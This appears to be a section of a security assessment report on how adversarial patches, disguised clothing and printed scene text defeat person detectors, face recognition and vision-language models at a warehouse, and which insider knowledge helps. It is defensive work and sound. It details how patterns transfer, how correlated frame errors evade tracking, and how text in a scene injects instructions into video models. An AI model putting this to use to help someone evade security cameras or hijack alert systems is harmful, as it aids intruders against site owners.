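A 50% success rate is serious for a defender, but it might not be much use to an intruder who gets one chance. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, asked whether an attacker can tell in advance that a particular adversarial example will transfer. They trained 101 image classifiers with the same architecture, training data and algorithm, changing only the random numbers from which training started. One served as the substitute and the other 100 as targets.

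Examples made on the substitute fooled the targets 36% of the time on average, but only 23% of the time when they had to produce a specific wrong answer. Almost none worked on every target. Katzir and Elovici also tested a second substitute trained in exactly the same way. After excluding the examples that fooled no target, they found that the outcomes from the two substitutes agreed only 27% of the time. An insider who rebuilt the model from its architecture and training data could therefore still be wrong about whether a particular pattern would work on the original.

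Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer poses little threat when the attacker can't risk failing. Their example is someone trying to pass an airport's face recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success would be too low. This seems right for the airport but too reassuring as a general rule, because someone detected by a car park camera can often walk away and try again, and an employee refused entry at a door has an obvious excuse.

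These numbers may also understate transfer, because the method produced examples that only just fooled the substitute, so a slight difference between the substitute and the target could make them fail. In RAND's test, an attacker with the training data and architecture did almost as much damage as one with the parameters. The two results are compatible, since a rebuilt model can accurately predict how many examples will work without accurately predicting which ones.

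An insider who has the model's parameters can run a working copy at home and find its failures there, where no guard or log will record the attempts. A copy of the vendor's software or a spare door reader could offer some of the same benefit without revealing the parameters, so the assessor should count these as sensitive too.

### How well patterns transfer between person detectors

Face recognition results do not apply directly to the detectors that monitor car parks or corridors, because an intruder only has to avoid detection and doesn't need to resemble anyone. Most of the evidence on these detectors concerns YOLO, a large family of fast, publicly available detectors.

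Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, made 280 adversarial patches using 28 detectors and measured how much they reduced each detector's performance. Many patches did substantial damage even to detectors with quite different architectures. The results depended heavily on which detector the team used to make the patch, and knowing the exact target detector did not always lead to the most effective patch. One group of detectors lost more performance to patches made on almost any other group than to patches made on itself. This is likely because the standard method of making patches worked badly on that group, in which case a skilled insider could probably improve on it.

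This test did not measure an attacker with no knowledge of the target, because all 28 detectors had learned from the same public image collection and all but one group belonged to the YOLO family. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) also found that its patterns transferred across YOLO versions. They reduced average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, by a mean of about 0.37 compared with plain reference patterns.

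Transfer to a different family of detectors is less certain. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared seven published patches made on an early YOLO version. The patches defeated that detector in 40% to 69% of cases, but Faster R-CNN, which has a different design, in only 20% to 30%. Plain and random patterns succeeded in up to 17% and 6% of cases respectively, so the patches kept some of their effect but lost around half or more.

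Their results for their own patterns are harder to interpret. In one test, patterns made using YOLO detectors defeated Faster R-CNN in 4% to 30% of cases, but another of their comparisons gives 79% for a pattern made using the early YOLO version. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between the two families in both directions. Choosing an unusual detector may therefore make an outsider's work harder, but a site should not rely on it as its main protection.

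Replacing an old detector has clearer benefits. Huang and colleagues also tried the seven older patches on three YOLO versions released between 2023 and 2025. With six of the patches, the newer detectors still found 92% to 98% of the people. The seventh patch reduced this to 83% on one detector, and the team's own pattern reduced it to 64%. But the newest of the three detectors found at least 92% of the people with every pattern.

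A former employee's knowledge of the old detector may lose most of its value, but only if the vendor has replaced the model and not just the screens and menus.

### When a product is built on a public model

Training a vision model from scratch is expensive, so developers often start with a public base model, or backbone, and train it further, which is called fine-tuning. The vendor can keep the resulting parameters secret, but anyone can still download the base model, and much of what the product has learned may come from it.

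Arakelyan and colleagues examined how much protection fine-tuning gives. They trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public base models and made about 20,000 comparisons, varying what the attacker knew about the target's training. One test compared an attacker who had only the public base model's parameters with an attacker who knew the entire training recipe, including the data, but had neither the base model's parameters nor the target's. On average, the first attacker did at least as well as the second.

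Keeping the training recipe secret may therefore do little to protect a vendor if the base model is known. However, the direct comparison used only one base model, so the result might differ for others. All the tests also used small digital changes to whole images, which transferred well on most of the closed-set networks in *FACESEC*. A printed pattern may not benefit as much from a public base model. The claim that knowing the base model works better than attacking through queries is also limited, because Arakelyan and colleagues allowed only 10 queries per image, far below the budgets they describe as typical.

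They found that the most useful fact about fine-tuning was whether the developer had retrained the whole model or only its last layers. Retraining the whole model made attacks built on fine-tuned substitute models much less effective, whereas a model with only new last layers was almost as vulnerable as if the attacker had its parameters. Attacks computed directly on the public base model remained effective in both cases. A vendor's statement that it has "customised" a model is therefore weak evidence of security unless the vendor explains which parts it retrained.

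A shared base model could also make several functions fail together. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) altered images to disrupt only the features that a public base model extracts from them, regardless of how a system would use those features. The altered images disrupted tasks as different as classifying pictures and outlining objects. If a warehouse uses one product to detect people and another to describe the scene in words, and both rely on the same base model, the second is a weaker check on the first than it appears. The changes were again digital and were not tested on surveillance cameras, so they show only a possible shared weakness.

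Vendors may be able to reduce the exposure during fine-tuning. *TransferBreaker* (2026) did so for speech recognition by adding adversarial examples generated on the public base model to the training data. This worked substantially better against attacks developed on the base model than more general adversarial training did. Whether it would work as well for cameras is unknown.

Public base models also narrow the gap between insiders and outsiders, because an outsider may guess the right one. Suppose a pattern works 92% of the time if the attacker has chosen the right model and 1% of the time otherwise, as in the most extreme *FACESEC* case. With five equally likely candidates, an outsider who picks one at random has about a 19% chance of success. With two candidates, the chance rises to about 47%. An insider who knows the model has a 92% chance in both cases. Knowing the model therefore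 helps an attacker less when nearly everyone in the industry uses the same one, or when the vendor names it in a brochure.

### Which information to protect first

The parameters of the deployed model need the strictest protection. They made wearable patterns almost certain to work in *FACESEC*'s digital tests, they were usually necessary for impersonation, and they let an attacker rehearse. RAND's results suggest that someone with both the architecture and the training data can achieve most of the same success without the parameters. A developer who took both when leaving the vendor could therefore be nearly as able to attack the system as one who took the parameter file, so the vendor should avoid giving the same people access to both unless their work requires it.

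For an unmodified public model, the model's name is the only secret left to protect. If the vendor has fine-tuned a public model, the assessor should treat the base model's name, its version and the extent of the retraining as the next most sensitive facts. Installers, support staff and administrators may know these details, and might mention them in a support forum or a job advertisement without realising that they matter. Keeping them confidential takes little effort and is worth doing, but it is a weak control because many people need to know them and an outsider might guess them.

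Knowing whether a model has been hardened against attack also helps an attacker. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine kinds of attack across 181 image classifiers. Attackers did better when their substitute model and the target were both hardened or both ordinary. Against ordinary models, matching the target in this way gained attackers an average of 49 percentage points on one set of images and 25 on another. Against hardened models, the gain was about 5 and 2 points, even with the least effective hardened substitute.

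An outsider will probably assume that a model is ordinary, so an owner whose model is ordinary gains little by hiding that fact. An owner with a hardened model gains slightly more from secrecy. This may not hold for person detectors, where the evidence is mixed. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) tested patches on 21 unhardened detectors. Patches made on models hardened for more rounds did more damage under one training scheme and less under another. Customers still need to know before buying whether a product has any protection, so a vendor could tell them in confidence and leave the details out of its advertising.

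Protecting training data is a lower priority against this threat. On its own, it added 2 points in RAND's test and at most 8 on average in *FACESEC*, although both figures might be higher for an attacker who would otherwise have no similar images. Zhang and colleagues still advise protecting it along with the details of the model. Vendors also have other reasons to protect it, because it may include people's faces and is a target for poisoning.

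The order may differ for a particular product, because knowing the architecture was worth 4 points on one network and 91 on another in the same study. A large customer can ask the vendor to run the comparison on the model being sold, with at least one attacker who knows only the public base model and one who has the deployed parameters. If the two do equally well, restricting access to the parameter file will make little difference, and the money is better spent on a stronger model or on checks that do not depend on the model.

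## Judging whether laboratory results hold at an installed camera

Most of the success rates in the previous section come from digital tests. At an installed camera, a pattern also has to survive printing, the light in the car park, the lens and the camera's own image processing, and keep working as the wearer moves. Published attacks usually do worse under these conditions, by an amount that depends on the site, so an assessor needs to check what a published figure measured before relying on it.

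### Questions to ask about a success rate

The 2026 survey by Dela Cruz and colleagues offers a way to organise the questions. It sorts attacks by four properties: whether the system under attack judges single frames or evidence gathered over time, which sensors it uses, what object carries the pattern, and what failure the attacker wants. It also describes five stages of testing:

1. Digital tests on a single model, scored frame by frame.
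2. Laboratory tests of a printed or worn pattern at short range.
3. Tests at different distances and with different cameras.
4. Tests of whether the failure lasts over many frames and disrupts tracking.
5. Tests on visible-light and thermal cameras together, including patterns the wearer can switch on.

Most papers cover the early stages, and far fewer cover all five. For the warehouse, the assessor could base the following questions on the survey, adding one about the people watching the screens.

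| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Was the test digital or physical? | A digital test leaves out printing, lighting and the camera. |
| Did it score single frames or a whole passage? | A detector may miss someone in most frames and still find them on the way past. |
| How many cameras and distances did it cover? | A pattern that works on one camera may fail on the next. |
| Did it include thermal cameras? | A pattern made for visible light may have no effect on heat. |
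| What did the person wear or carry? | A guard would stop someone holding a large printed board. |
| Did anyone watch the feed? | A person may notice what the model misses. |

The five stages are more useful as a checklist than as a ranking. A site without thermal cameras can ignore the fifth, while a study that tested thermal cameras but never ran a tracker has not addressed the fourth. According to the survey, results from visible light alone can misstate the risk in either direction. A thermal camera might detect an intruder whom a printed shirt hides from the colour camera, but an attack that fails in daylight might still work at a site that depends on thermal cameras at night.

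The meaning of a reported figure also depends on the attacker's aim. A paper that reports only missed detections would not show whether the tracker had switched to the wrong person, which can be the more serious failure.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe clothing that looks like an ordinary black T-shirt until the wearer activates a hidden pattern, so a guard who checked people at the gate would see nothing odd. They report that the clothing can evade both visible and infrared detection. Dela Cruz and colleagues conclude from this work that a system which seems stable under passive observation may still fail once someone activates the pattern.

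### The drone trial

For RAND's report, Zhang and colleagues tested digital patches in the field. They drove a Jeep through dense foliage and open desert, with and without printed versions of the patches, while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. Three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images, analysed the video. The team had full knowledge of all three detectors, which gave the attacker the best possible conditions.

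In the digital test, patches cut the detectors' performance nearly to zero. The printed patches worked much less reliably, and their effect depended heavily on altitude. At about 100 feet, they could make a detector mark the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height they stopped working, because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

The digital and printed tests also used different images, however. The team added digital patches to the same image collections the detectors had learned from, but tested printed patches on new footage of a Jeep, which none of the detectors had learned as its own category. Two of the three models were not designed for desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. Some of the gap between the digital and printed results may therefore come from the change of scene. Zhang and colleagues also describe the printed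 results in words and sample images without giving a success rate, so the size of the gap is unknown.

The 100-foot limit depended on how much detail of the pattern reached the detector, which varies with the lens and resolution as well as the distance, so 100 feet is not a safe distance for other cameras. A sharper camera might extend the range at which a pattern works, though it would also give the detector a better view of the person.

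### From single frames to a whole passage

Zhang and colleagues argue that even an almost perfect patch would not hide a moving vehicle for long. If an attack succeeds in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the detector still finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average, or about once every 3.3 seconds. They consider that enough for a clever algorithm to build an accurate track. In general, if the attack succeeds in a share *s* of frames at *f* frames a second, the average time between detections is 1 / (*f* × (1 − *s*)) seconds.

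The calculation assumes, as stated in a note, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. On that assumption, a person with a 99% chance of going undetected in each frame has a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of going undetected in all 300 frames of a 10-second walk across the camera's view.

Neighbouring frames are unlikely to be so independent. Someone walking at normal speed moves less than 5 centimetres between frames, so the light, distance and angle hardly change, and a model that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next. The drone trial also suggests this, because a patch that works at one altitude and fails at another will succeed in many consecutive frames while the drone stays at the right height.

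To see how much this matters, suppose the attack's result stays the same for a fixed time and is then drawn again, still with a 99% chance of success.

| How long each result lasts | Separate draws in 10 seconds | Chance of no detection |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 300 | 5% |
| Half a second | 20 | 82% |
| One second | 10 | 90% |
| The whole passage | 1 | 99% |

In every row, the attack succeeds in an average of 99% of frames, but the intruder's chance of crossing undetected ranges from 5% to 99%. If each result lasts a second, detection takes about 100 seconds on average instead of 3.3.

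The calculation also depends on how the software responds to a single detection. Many false alarms last only a frame or two, so an owner may want the system to wait for more evidence. If the system required three detections in a row and the frames really were independent, the average wait for an alarm would be more than nine hours. If it instead required any three detections within the 10 seconds, it would raise an alarm in about 58% of passages. The assessor therefore has to ask about the alarm rule as well as the detector.

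Evidence from people walking past a real camera also suggests that errors persist from frame to frame. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) filmed 39 volunteers approaching a camera placed as it would be at an access gate. The software identified each person by a majority vote over frames sampled from the video. Raising the sampling rate from 2 frames a second to 5 or 10 did not significantly change accuracy. If the errors had been random from one frame to the next, a vote over more frames should have corrected more of them.

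Some volunteers were hard to recognise even without a disguise. The hardest white participant was eight times as difficult to identify as the easiest, and the people who were hardest to recognise had all paused in front of the camera for a few seconds. These were failures of recognition, not detection, and nobody wore a computed pattern, so the missing number for an adversarial patch cannot be taken from these results. However, the results do make it unsafe to assume that a longer look will fix the problem.

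If a study reports only an error rate per frame, the assessor can't work out the rate per passage without knowing how long the errors last. A study can avoid this problem by reporting the share of complete passages in which the system raised no alarm, along with the longest run of missed frames.

### RAND's case that the risk is lower than it seems

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. The attacker needs a lot of knowledge and cannot control the angle or scale at which a drone or aircraft films the target. They estimate that a patch meant for real surveillance distances would have to be at least the size of a football field. They also tried to reproduce published attacks. Many worked, but some did not, so they suspect that the literature contains cherry-picked examples.

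Zhang and colleagues also argue that an attacker can often do better with a simpler method, though they measured this on voice recordings, not cameras. A computed attack on recordings of Chinese speakers reduced a model's accuracy in identifying the speaker from 82% to 70%. Ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the computed attack was designed to fool a different kind of speech model. They also note that newer audio attacks, published while they were working, were more capable and might be approaching practical use.

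The argument about simpler methods still seems sound for cameras. Someone who crosses the warehouse car park behind a delivery van is hidden from both the detector and the guard, and doesn't need to know anything about the model. A computed pattern fools only the software, and may make its wearer more noticeable to people.

That disadvantage disappears if nobody is watching the video. In RAND's military scenario, people reviewed only what the AI had flagged, because there was too much video to watch. Many commercial sites work the same way, with a guard who responds to alarms but otherwise ignores the dozen screens. An intruder in a conspicuous shirt could cross such a site in full view of a camera and go unnoticed until someone searches the recording after a theft.

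The authors acknowledge limits to this conclusion. They tested only a few models and left out decoys, which are meant to overwhelm staff with false alarms. They also expected the field to change, and their report dates from 2022.

### Why a doorway is different

An attacker at a staff entrance doesn't face several of the obstacles that RAND's attacker faced. The camera doesn't move, people stop at about the same distance from it, and the lighting may be the same all year. An employee who comes in that way every morning also knows these conditions. The difficulty of making a pattern work from any height and angle is therefore little evidence of how hard it would be to make one work at a door.

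However, the same conditions help the recognition system. Petrelli and colleagues first sent 14 volunteers past cameras in a corridor, a hall and a mock control gate. Recognition worked poorly in the corridor, where the light varied, and in the hall, where the camera pointed down from a corner of the ceiling. It worked best at the gate, where people faced the camera in good light.

They then tested simple physical disguises at the gate with the larger group. The volunteers wore items that professional designers had invented without knowledge of the software. Among the 22 white participants, the best models available in late 2022 recognised everyone without a disguise but only 18% to 82% of those wearing one, depending on the item. The best models available in January 2024 recognised 45% to 100% of the disguised participants. Recognition rose most for one of the most effective disguises, from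 18% to 76%.

These figures overstate how well the software would work at a real door, because they use the best configuration for each disguise, chosen after the fact, and a real door runs only one. Recognition also fell as more people were enrolled. With a single recent configuration, adding 3,000 faces to the original 39 lowered recognition of undisguised white participants only from 100% to 95%, but lowered it from 62% to 20% for one disguise. A test with a few dozen enrolled faces may therefore poorly predict how the software would perform at a company with several thousand employees.

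A door stays locked when the software finds no match, so the danger there is a match with the wrong person. In the first round of tests, the software mistook undisguised white participants for one particular volunteer 55 times, and disguised ones for him about 950 times. These counts exaggerate the effect of disguise, because each participant wore a series of disguises but made only one undisguised walk. They still show that a disguise can accidentally produce a false match, which a one-to-many door might accept. Deliberately matching a chosen employee is harder, as the impersonation results in the previous section showed.

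The earlier digital results for wearable patterns may carry over to a doorway better than to a car park, because pictures taken at a doorway vary less. But neither Petrelli and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a computed pattern on someone who knew the door's model, so we can only guess how much results at a doorway would still differ from the digital ones.

RAND's argument from changing distances and angles is therefore weak at the warehouse's staff entrance and somewhat stronger in the car park, where a person crosses a fixed camera's view at varying distances. Its argument from simpler methods is stronger at the entrance than in RAND's own scenario, because an employee can lend a badge or hold the door open. An assessor could reasonably rank a computed pattern below both methods without assuming that the pattern would fail.

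The defender's own figures need the same scrutiny. Petrelli and colleagues cite accuracy of 96% to 99% for face recognition with perfect light and a fixed pose. In a live British police trial in 2018, only 8 of the software's 42 matches were correct. In a later police study, which filmed volunteers on London streets in 2022, the software identified 89% of them. These figures measure different things, but they vary so widely that a risk register should not list a vendor's laboratory accuracy as the accuracy of the installed camera.

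### The public demonstrations of 2026

In August 2026, the cybersecurity professional Bill Swearingen spoke at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas about noRecognition, his project that generates patterns for clothing and vehicles. He had worked with the video channel Donut Media to cover a small car with one of the patterns and drive it past a licence plate camera. According to TechSpot, he told a reporter, "We proved it was effective."

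Early coverage mostly accepted this. The security company Bitdefender reported that the camera recorded the car but that its detection software logged nothing. The motoring site Carscoops said in the headline of its story, *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026), that the cameras couldn't tell it was a car.

The video showed a more mixed result. Carscoops reported in September that the camera was more than 90% confident that the uncovered car was a vehicle. It still detected the car after the team covered the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera apparently used the car's heat and other cues as well as its general shape. It failed to trigger only after the team covered so much of the car that the driver couldn't see out of the side windows. Carscoops concluded that the team had "barely" beaten the camera and called the method wildly impractical.

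By the questions above, this test is stronger evidence than much of the academic literature because it was physical and used a type of camera that is installed in the field. But it involved one car and one camera, the published accounts omit the number of passes, and the maker of the pattern took part. Anyone watching the road would have noticed the car immediately. The test shows that a failure is possible under favourable conditions, but it doesn't provide a failure rate that an assessor could use.

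Swearingen's larger numbers come from about 31.7 million digital trials, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*. The count reflects how extensively he searched for patterns, but the evidence is still at the first of the survey's five stages.

Swearingen's patterns reportedly defeat all 11 of the open-source detectors he tried, but a buyer should not expect one shirt to defeat them all. He told Fast Company Middle East that he could beat any single model but was still looking for one pattern that would work across many. A site's owner therefore has some reason to care whether an insider knows which detector the site runs. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't train against them, which is sensible but also prevents anyone else from checking them. He was raising money for the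 clothing at the time, and had collected more than $40,000 against a target of $5,000.

A test of garments already on sale also had mixed results. For Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a journalist walked in front of a consumer security camera, first in ordinary clothes and then in each product. Every garment from two of the makers got her past the camera without an alert, but the same garments failed against a program that detects human body poses. The test involved only one person and one camera, but it is informative because the wearer and the clothes stayed the same while the software changed.

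For the review, the journalist also tried glasses meant to defeat face recognition. The camera still sent an alert that a human was present, but her phone no longer recognised her. At a staff entrance that uses face recognition, the same failure would only have kept her out.

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater", meaning that it makes people feel protected without protecting them. He argues that nobody has reason to trust it without serious testing, and that even a successful test could become worthless when the recognition software changes. He published this the day before the Def Con presentation, so he was not judging the car, but nothing in the later accounts of that test answers his objection.

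People who design such patterns largely accept the point about software updates. In The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology*, the founder of one clothing company said it was "not possible" for its garments to remain effective forever. Harvey, the artist behind the early face camouflage project CV Dazzle, describes its designs as always specific to the wearer and the algorithm. His first ones targeted a face detector popular at the time.

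Schneier is concerned about the wearer, who may face serious consequences if the clothing fails. A wearer should assume that an untested garment doesn't work. A warehouse owner can't safely make the same assumption, because a lack of serious testing isn't evidence that the garment would fail against the cameras in the car park. Software updates don't guarantee that older patterns will fail either, because a site that delays installing them still runs the detector those patterns were made for.

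## Assessing models that describe video in words

A vision-language model works from a written instruction as well as the video. A guard can use one to search footage by description, but a sign in the background or the wording of the instruction can change its answer. The assessor therefore has to examine the model, the instruction, and the rules for handling the answers.

### What these models do in a control room

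The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes software for building such systems, and its documentation shows what was available in 2026. An operator can search stored or live video in plain language, or have the software condense an hour of footage into a list of timestamped events. NVIDIA's *Alert Verification* describes two ways to produce alerts. In one, a conventional detector raises a possible alert and the vision-language model then reviews a short clip. In the other, the model checks the live video continuously, which takes more computing power.

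Suppose the warehouse uses the first arrangement, and the detector reports a person in the car park at 2 a.m. The model receives the clip and the operator's question, and NVIDIA's software records the alert as confirmed, rejected or unverified. If the site forwards only confirmed alerts and the model wrongly answers "no", the guard never hears about the intruder. Mistakes in the other uses cause harm later. An investigator who searches for a theft and gets no results may conclude that the cameras missed it, and a manager who reads only the summary won't know what it left out.

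NVIDIA's current examples cover warehouse safety and city traffic, though an earlier release included a public safety example that checked triggered alarms. The documentation doesn't show how many security control rooms use any of this.

*MonitorVLM-v2* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model in a working mine for safety monitoring, not security. For four months, the model checked 10 underground cameras for breaches of 35 safety rules. It found 89 violations that people confirmed, while inspectors watching the same cameras found 32. The comparison favours the model because it ran around the clock and the inspectors covered only 18 hours a day. But even if a quarter of its findings came from the other six hours, it found about twice as many as the inspectors during the hours they covered. The inspectors found seven violations that the model missed, and how many both missed is unknown.

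Nobody in the mine was trying to deceive the cameras, and a person checked every finding before it was accepted. The results show that such a model can help a site where people check its findings, but not how it would perform against an intruder who knows how it works.

The models can also make ordinary errors often. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) tested four models as a way for police to search surveillance footage. They checked 5,909 frames by hand. The most cautious model flagged 25% of the frames that showed the crime and 6% of those that didn't. The least cautious flagged 95% and 82%, so an officer using it would still have to watch most of the footage. The most cautious model is more useful than the 25% suggests, because it flagged at least one frame in 67% of the crime videos, and an investigator may need only one to find the right video.

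### Why a single success rate says less

A conventional person detector produces boxes and confidence scores, so an assessor can count missed people and false detections. A vision-language model can also misdescribe the actions of a person it has identified correctly, return a refusal instead of an answer, or repeat a claim from a poster in the video.

The model converts the image into numbers and processes them together with the operator's instruction. It cannot reliably treat words in the scene only as something to describe, so it may follow the words on the poster as if the operator had written them.

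The operator's wording can cause failures even without an attacker. Cavasin and colleagues worded each question in three ways. With one wording, a model answered "uncertain" for 80% of the frames, and their system raised no alert for such answers. The model flagged only 17% of the relevant frames with that wording, compared with an average of 41% across all three. An accuracy figure therefore applies to a model used with a particular instruction, and a vendor who quotes one should be able to supply that instruction.

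### How small models compare with detectors

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, compared vision-language models small enough to run on a local device with conventional detectors. They used full knowledge of each of the 11 models to make a separate adversarial patch for it, then added the patch digitally to pictures that each showed one person. A model failed if it didn't draw a box that sufficiently overlapped the person.

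Any square on someone's chest hides part of the body, so the team first repeated the test with a plain grey square of the same size. They then counted only the pictures in which the model still found the person, which excluded failures that covering the body would cause by itself. The failure rate is *F* / |*G*|, where *G* is the set of counted pictures and *F* is the number of them in which the patch causes a failure.

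The team used one set of 331 pictures similar to those used to make the patches and another of 999 street scenes filmed from a moving vehicle.

| Kind of model | Models tested | Failure rate, similar pictures | Failure rate, street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with fixed categories | 3 | 62–78% | 39–86% |
| Detector that accepts a written category | 3 | 18–64% | 25–62% |
| Small vision-language model | 5 | 9–58% | 6–40% |

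Liang and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the individual model than on its family. Two of the vision-language models failed more often than two of the detectors on the similar pictures, and the best detector outperformed three of the five vision-language models. The vision-language models failed less often on average, at 31% against 57% for the detectors, but there is good reason not to rely on that difference.

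The three vision-language models with the lowest failure rates on the similar pictures write a box's coordinates as ordinary text, and they tend to produce a box whether or not they detect the person. The patches worked by suppressing boxes, so they were poorly suited to attacking these models. But every picture contained a person, and the models were instructed to locate that person. A control room more often needs to know whether anyone is there. A model that always draws a box would do well in this test but would also report a person in an empty car park.

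The team also separated failures with no box from failures with a box in the wrong place, either on the patch or elsewhere. They consider misplaced boxes potentially more dangerous because other software can't distinguish them from correct ones. Misplaced boxes are more dangerous for a robot that steers by the box, or for a site that uses its position to decide whether somebody has crossed a fence line. But if the alarm sounds for any detected person, a missing box is worse, because a misplaced one still alerts the guard.

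A lower failure rate can mislead a buyer. The vision-language model that failed most often on the similar pictures had a failure rate of 58% on them and 35% on the street scenes. But it found only 28% of the people in the street scenes when they wore no patch, so the 35% covers only the few pictures it could handle in the first place.

All of this evidence comes from the first of the five testing stages described earlier, because nobody printed a patch or filmed one. The largest of the five models had about 3 billion parameters, and larger models that run on a remote server may behave differently. The study is a good reason for the warehouse not to accept a vision-language model as a security upgrade merely because it is newer than the detector it replaces.

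### Text and objects in physical tests

In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) physically tested attacks that use text in the scene. They photographed printed text with smart glasses and gave more than 200 of the pictures to 12 models. At 1 metre, the text produced the answer the attacker wanted in 7% to 67% of attempts, depending on the model. At 2.5 metres, the most susceptible model's rate fell to 29% and two models were never misled. Lighting and viewing angle generally mattered less than distance.

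Those rates combine six tasks, and the results for individual tasks are more worrying. In bright light and within 2 metres, the most susceptible model gave the attacker's answer every time on three tasks, including one about whether the way ahead was safe. The paper's abstract gives 60% as the highest real-world rate, which doesn't match these results, so an assessor should use the per-task figures. Larger models were generally easier to mislead, so a site shouldn't assume that a more capable model will be safer.

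In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested six models using a camera on a small ground vehicle. Text in the scene changed the models' navigation answers in 80% to 98% of attempts, but in only 5% to 36% at 5 metres. They counted an attempt as a success if the attacker's chosen word appeared in the answer. Li and colleagues also required the answer to meet the attacker's aim, and in their navigation test they excluded answers that attributed the direction to the text. Ling and Hu's looser criterion may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Their six models were also older, and vendors have since replaced them.

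Other work supports the general finding. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by an average of 26% when real-world images contained misleading text. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) found that susceptibility differs so much between models that no single defence will suit them all.

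Patterned objects can also mislead models that interpret video, although the closest physical test used models that choose from a list of actions instead of answering in words. In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) printed patterns made with full knowledge of one such model and filmed them on real objects. The patterns changed 32% of that model's correct predictions about what would happen next and 28% of its correct identifications of the current action.

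None of these teams tested a surveillance camera or a system that checks alerts. The distances don't apply directly either, for the same reason as in the drone trial. People stand close to the camera at the warehouse's staff entrance, so it is probably more exposed than the far side of the car park.

### What inside knowledge means here

The attackers in both physical text studies had no access to the models' parameters and didn't know what question the user would ask. For a detector or a face recognition model, parameters were often the most valuable thing an insider could take. For a model that describes video in words, they may matter less, and the operator's instruction and the rules for passing on alerts may matter more. Experiments support only part of this argument.

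| What an insider might know | What researchers have measured | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | Text changed answers in physical tests without them. With them, digital patches caused failures in 9–58% of similar pictures. | That parameters add less here than for a detector. No study compared both kinds of attack on the same model. |
| The operator's instruction | Some attacks lost much of their effect when the attacker didn't know the user's question. | That reading a site's instruction would help an insider to a similar degree. |
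| The rules for passing on alerts | Nothing, for an attacker. | That knowing which answers suppress an alert would show an insider which error to aim for. |

Ling and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much knowing a model's instructions helps an attacker. In their simulations, three earlier attack methods were much less effective without knowledge of the user's question. Their own method didn't need the question, so keeping an instruction secret would stop only some attackers.

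In a related test, Liang and colleagues kept each patch the same and reworded the instruction. One model's failure rate fell from 58% to between 28% and 46%, but another's rose from 9% to between 20% and 43%. An outsider who guesses the wording wrongly may therefore do worse or better than expected. An insider who has the exact wording and a copy of the model can find out in advance how well a patch works, just as an attacker with a detector's parameters can.

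A model's instructions are probably more useful to an insider at a surveillance site than to someone attacking a personal assistant. A control room applies the same instructions to every clip for months, whereas the wearer of smart glasses asks a different question each time. NVIDIA's software stores the instructions in a configuration file. NVIDIA's *Alerting Service* states that, before any further training, accuracy is "governed entirely by prompt design" and a few settings for each rule. Anyone who can edit that file can change what the system detects without altering the model. NVIDIA also tells customers to run the software on a trusted, isolated network and to provide their own authentication, so the assessor should find out who on that network can open the file.

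The rules for unclear footage deserve particular attention. In NVIDIA's warehouse example, the model checks reports of near misses between forklifts and pedestrians and rejects a report if the footage is too unclear to judge. This is sensible where workers and forklifts pass each other all day and most reports are harmless. If the warehouse used the same rule for its intruder alarm, a blocked or blurred view would suppress the alarm. A guard might well discover this by noticing which events don't trigger alerts.

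### What the assessor should recommend

One protection is to keep scene text away from the model unless the task needs it. Li and colleagues built a filter that finds text in the image, scores how likely it is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs anything suspicious before the image reaches the model. On the three tasks where attacks on the most susceptible model had a 100% success rate, the filter cut that rate to between 12% and 15%. The filter is a prototype, and the team didn't report testing it against an attacker who knew how it worked. It could also blur useful text, such as a warning sign, so guards and investigators should always have the original footage.

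If the task does require reading text, such as the name on a delivery van, a separate text reader can extract it and store it as data, so the model that assesses the alert doesn't have to process it. This design is reasonable, though none of these studies measured how well it works. Telling the model to ignore text is a weaker protection because the model may not follow the instruction.

The owner should also limit what the model may decide alone. It can safely rank alerts by urgency, suggest search results or draft a summary, as long as people can still access the underlying video. It shouldn't be able to close an intruder alert or unlock a door. The mine's system is a good example because its model could only choose one of the 35 rules or report no violation, and when it was unsure, it gave a person its three most likely answers. A fixed list stops text in the scene from producing an answer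 that nobody planned for, though the model can still choose the wrong answer from the list.

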